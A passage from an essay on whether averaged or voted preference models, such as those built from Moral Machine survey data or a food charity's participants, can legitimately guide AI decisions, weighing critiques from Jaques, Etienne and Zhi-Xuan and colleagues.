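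The mean vector is most plausibly typical of the voters when their fitted vectors lie close together, as the countries' vectors do in the Moral Machine data. A designer can check this by counting how many voters' vectors fall within, say, 30° of the mean. If few do, the mean may still be useful, but calling it "society's view" would be misleading.

### The outcome of a fair procedure

People often accept election results they consider wrong, because everybody had a say. A designer could likewise defend the collective model by how it was produced, without claiming that it is right, best or typical. On this view, voting has an advantage over raw averaging, which gives more influence to a person whose parameter vector has a larger magnitude. But an election's authority comes from more than its counting rule. Voters know that they are voting and what the vote will decide, can hear arguments beforehand,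 and can remove the winners later.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that AI systems which exercise power over people should follow standards that are legitimate as well as fair. They favour the view that designers must be able to justify those standards to each person affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. An average or a vote count does not provide that justification by itself, because a person harmed by the decision can still ask why those features, respondents and aggregation rule were chosen.

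The food charity came fairly close to meeting these conditions. Its participants knew what they were building and chose the models that would represent them. The Moral Machine is much further from meeting them. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that the website was originally built to understand how people make ethical decisions, and that their own work began when they realised the data could also be used to automate such decisions. People who answer a research survey haven't agreed to anyone using their answers to decide who dies in a crash.

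Acceptance is different from legitimacy. Conitzer and colleagues expect that consulting a broader group will produce broader support for a system. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out* argues that when people are free not to use a machine, even the best moral program philosophers could find would do no good if it clashed with users' preferences and nobody adopted it. That gives manufacturers a sound practical reason to study what customers will tolerate. But pedestrians can't opt out of other people's self-driving cars, so customers' acceptance doesn't show that the cars treat pedestrians fairly.

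Virtual democracy also raises the question of whether a predicted vote is a vote at all. Conitzer and colleagues mention "actual or simulated collective choices" together, without discussing the difference. One difference is that a predicted vote can be wrong. The fitted models in the food study mispredicted about one choice in six.

Even perfect accuracy wouldn't remove the difference between predicting a vote and casting one. If a government could predict every ballot correctly and therefore cancelled the election, the same party would win, but citizens would have lost something. Voters are responsible for the votes they cast, and until the last moment they can respond to a new argument, abstain or decide differently. A prediction is only evidence of what somebody would do, so in that respect virtual democracy resembles a very detailed opinion poll.

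People sometimes vote by standing instruction, as when a shareholder tells a representative in advance how to vote on certain matters, and we usually still count this as the shareholder's vote. A fitted model can play a similar role if its owner has inspected and corrected it, has authorised its use and can withdraw it. The food charity's participants did much of this, but the Moral Machine's visitors did none of it for Noothigattu and colleagues' system.

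A community could also hold a real vote on whether to adopt a collective model, after seeing how it decides a range of test cases. The model's authority would then rest on that vote. Whether the designer used averaging, pooling or Borda count would matter less, as long as people understood how the model would affect them.

### Objections to drawing policy from answers about single cases

Jaques also makes a more basic objection than the one about biased questions, which is that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A choice that seems acceptable in one emergency can be terrible as a rule for every car. If cars always swerved away from children, even when this meant hitting an elderly person, children could run about safely in a supermarket car park, but old people would almost certainly be run over there and so would lose access to public places. If cars instead spared pedestrians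 in the road by swerving onto the pavement, everybody would be safer walking in the road. And if cars spared only those who cross legally, the policy would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

The car-park example is exaggerated because it depends on emergencies being common, and most cars in a car park can brake. But even if the rule rarely applied, it would still give old people a lower standing than others. Jaques's general point still holds, and Flanigan and Si's proof about inseparable priorities supports it.

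The objection applies to the questions designers ask, and much less to how they combine the answers. Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare the overall results of whole heart-allocation policies, then averaged the fitted vectors. Awad and colleagues describe a similar question for cars. In their example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both save 80 lives, but they differ in who bears the remaining risk. This choice between policies arises from many small decisions, such as how much room a car leaves a cyclist. Awad and colleagues concede that answers to all-or-nothing dilemmas don't resolve it, though they consider them a useful starting point.

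Jaques would go further and change the situation itself. Guardrails, well-placed crossings and good sightlines reduce the number of cases in which a car can't stop. For the remaining cases, Jaques suggests that the right rule might involve chance, since it seems unfair to legislate winners and losers when so much depends on luck. No method of combining preferences can produce these solutions if every question offers only a choice between two groups of victims.

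In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, the philosopher Hubert Etienne (2020) warns against using the Moral Machine to decide what cars ought to do, and against its general approach to ethics. Rigley's (2022) summary reports three main arguments. The first is that visitors to the Moral Machine gave first reactions without reasoning about what is right, and in Etienne's words, "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". The second is that in ordinary life people reason about such dilemmas, debate them and keep their own opinions rather than settling them by vote. The third is that a car isn't a moral agent, so the chain of responsibility breaks when it makes an ethical decision. Etienne would leave such decisions to human drivers.

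Rigley finds the distinction between describing moral beliefs and justifying them most compelling, but isn't persuaded that autonomous systems should never take part in ethical decisions. A car without a driver has no human to hand the decision to. Whatever it does when its brakes fail, even braking in a straight line, follows from somebody's design. The responsibility can lie with the people who chose that design and the authorities who approved it, but only if they don't use the survey to avoid it. Awad and colleagues add that drivers in a crash act on reflex. Engineers can program a car in advance to do what people would want on reflection, which may be better than what a frightened driver does.

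That reply supports deciding in advance, but it doesn't show that the public's answers should determine the decision. Awad and colleagues agree that policy experts, not referendums, should settle ethical trade-offs, though their critics sometimes suppose they claim more for public opinion. In their view, experts should know what the public wants so that they can either accommodate it or explain why they won't, and they might use public preferences to break a tie among themselves. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, likewise treat such data as one input in seeking coherence between public attitudes and ethical principles. Policymakers can therefore disregard some popular preferences for stated reasons. Under either proposal, the collective model is evidence for the people who decide and has no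 authority of its own.

### Preferences as the aim of alignment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the criticism to AI alignment in general. They argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are useful information about what matters to people but the wrong target for an AI system. Preferences also change over time and adapt to circumstances, including oppressive ones. A system that aims to satisfy them cannot tell which changes it should respect.

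Equal weights can make matters worse when most of the people who label harmful content don't notice certain forms of discrimination, because a system trained on their pooled judgments will almost certainly cause harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest other rules, such as selecting annotators from the groups most directly affected or letting copyright holders veto the copying of their work. They also distinguish the procedure a system uses from the standard that makes its decisions right. A designer could therefore use a mean or a Borda count where it serves people well, without claiming that its output defines what is good.

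They are most sceptical of a single powerful system that optimises the combined preferences of humanity. It would face the computational problems that economists have long raised against central planning. Developers answer to investors and governments, so none of them has an incentive to build an impartial system, and whoever did build it would hold enormous power. They instead propose many systems, each following standards that suit its role and have been negotiated by the people affected. For example, self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would help its user without harming others.

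Much of this doesn't apply to small applications. A charity that combines the priorities of a few dozen participants isn't planning an economy, and those participants did negotiate how the system would work. For larger systems, the proposal has to explain what happens when negotiation fails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people can agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes, and that groups can run separate systems when these hardly affect outsiders. They acknowledge that disagreement is more dangerous when a system does serious harm to others. A car that must hit somebody is a clear case. They also suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to, but this requires predicting what people would agree to, which raises the same doubts as predicting their votes.

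Noothigattu and colleagues could reply that their system fills this gap. They intend it only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and no legal constraint dictates what to do. So the collective model can't override a traffic law or a ban on considering age, and it has no role in a car park where the car can brake. Without it, the manufacturer would often make the choice. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, told a conference in Toulouse that such decisions "cannot be left to the car makers", as VentureBeat reported.

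This defence works best where the law has ruled out the worst uses of the model. If no law covers a case, the car will act on whatever biases the answers contain, and the rarity of such cases doesn't help the person it hits. The defence also doesn't extend to other applications. The food charity's system ranks recipients for every donation, and a reward model shapes every answer a language model learns to give.
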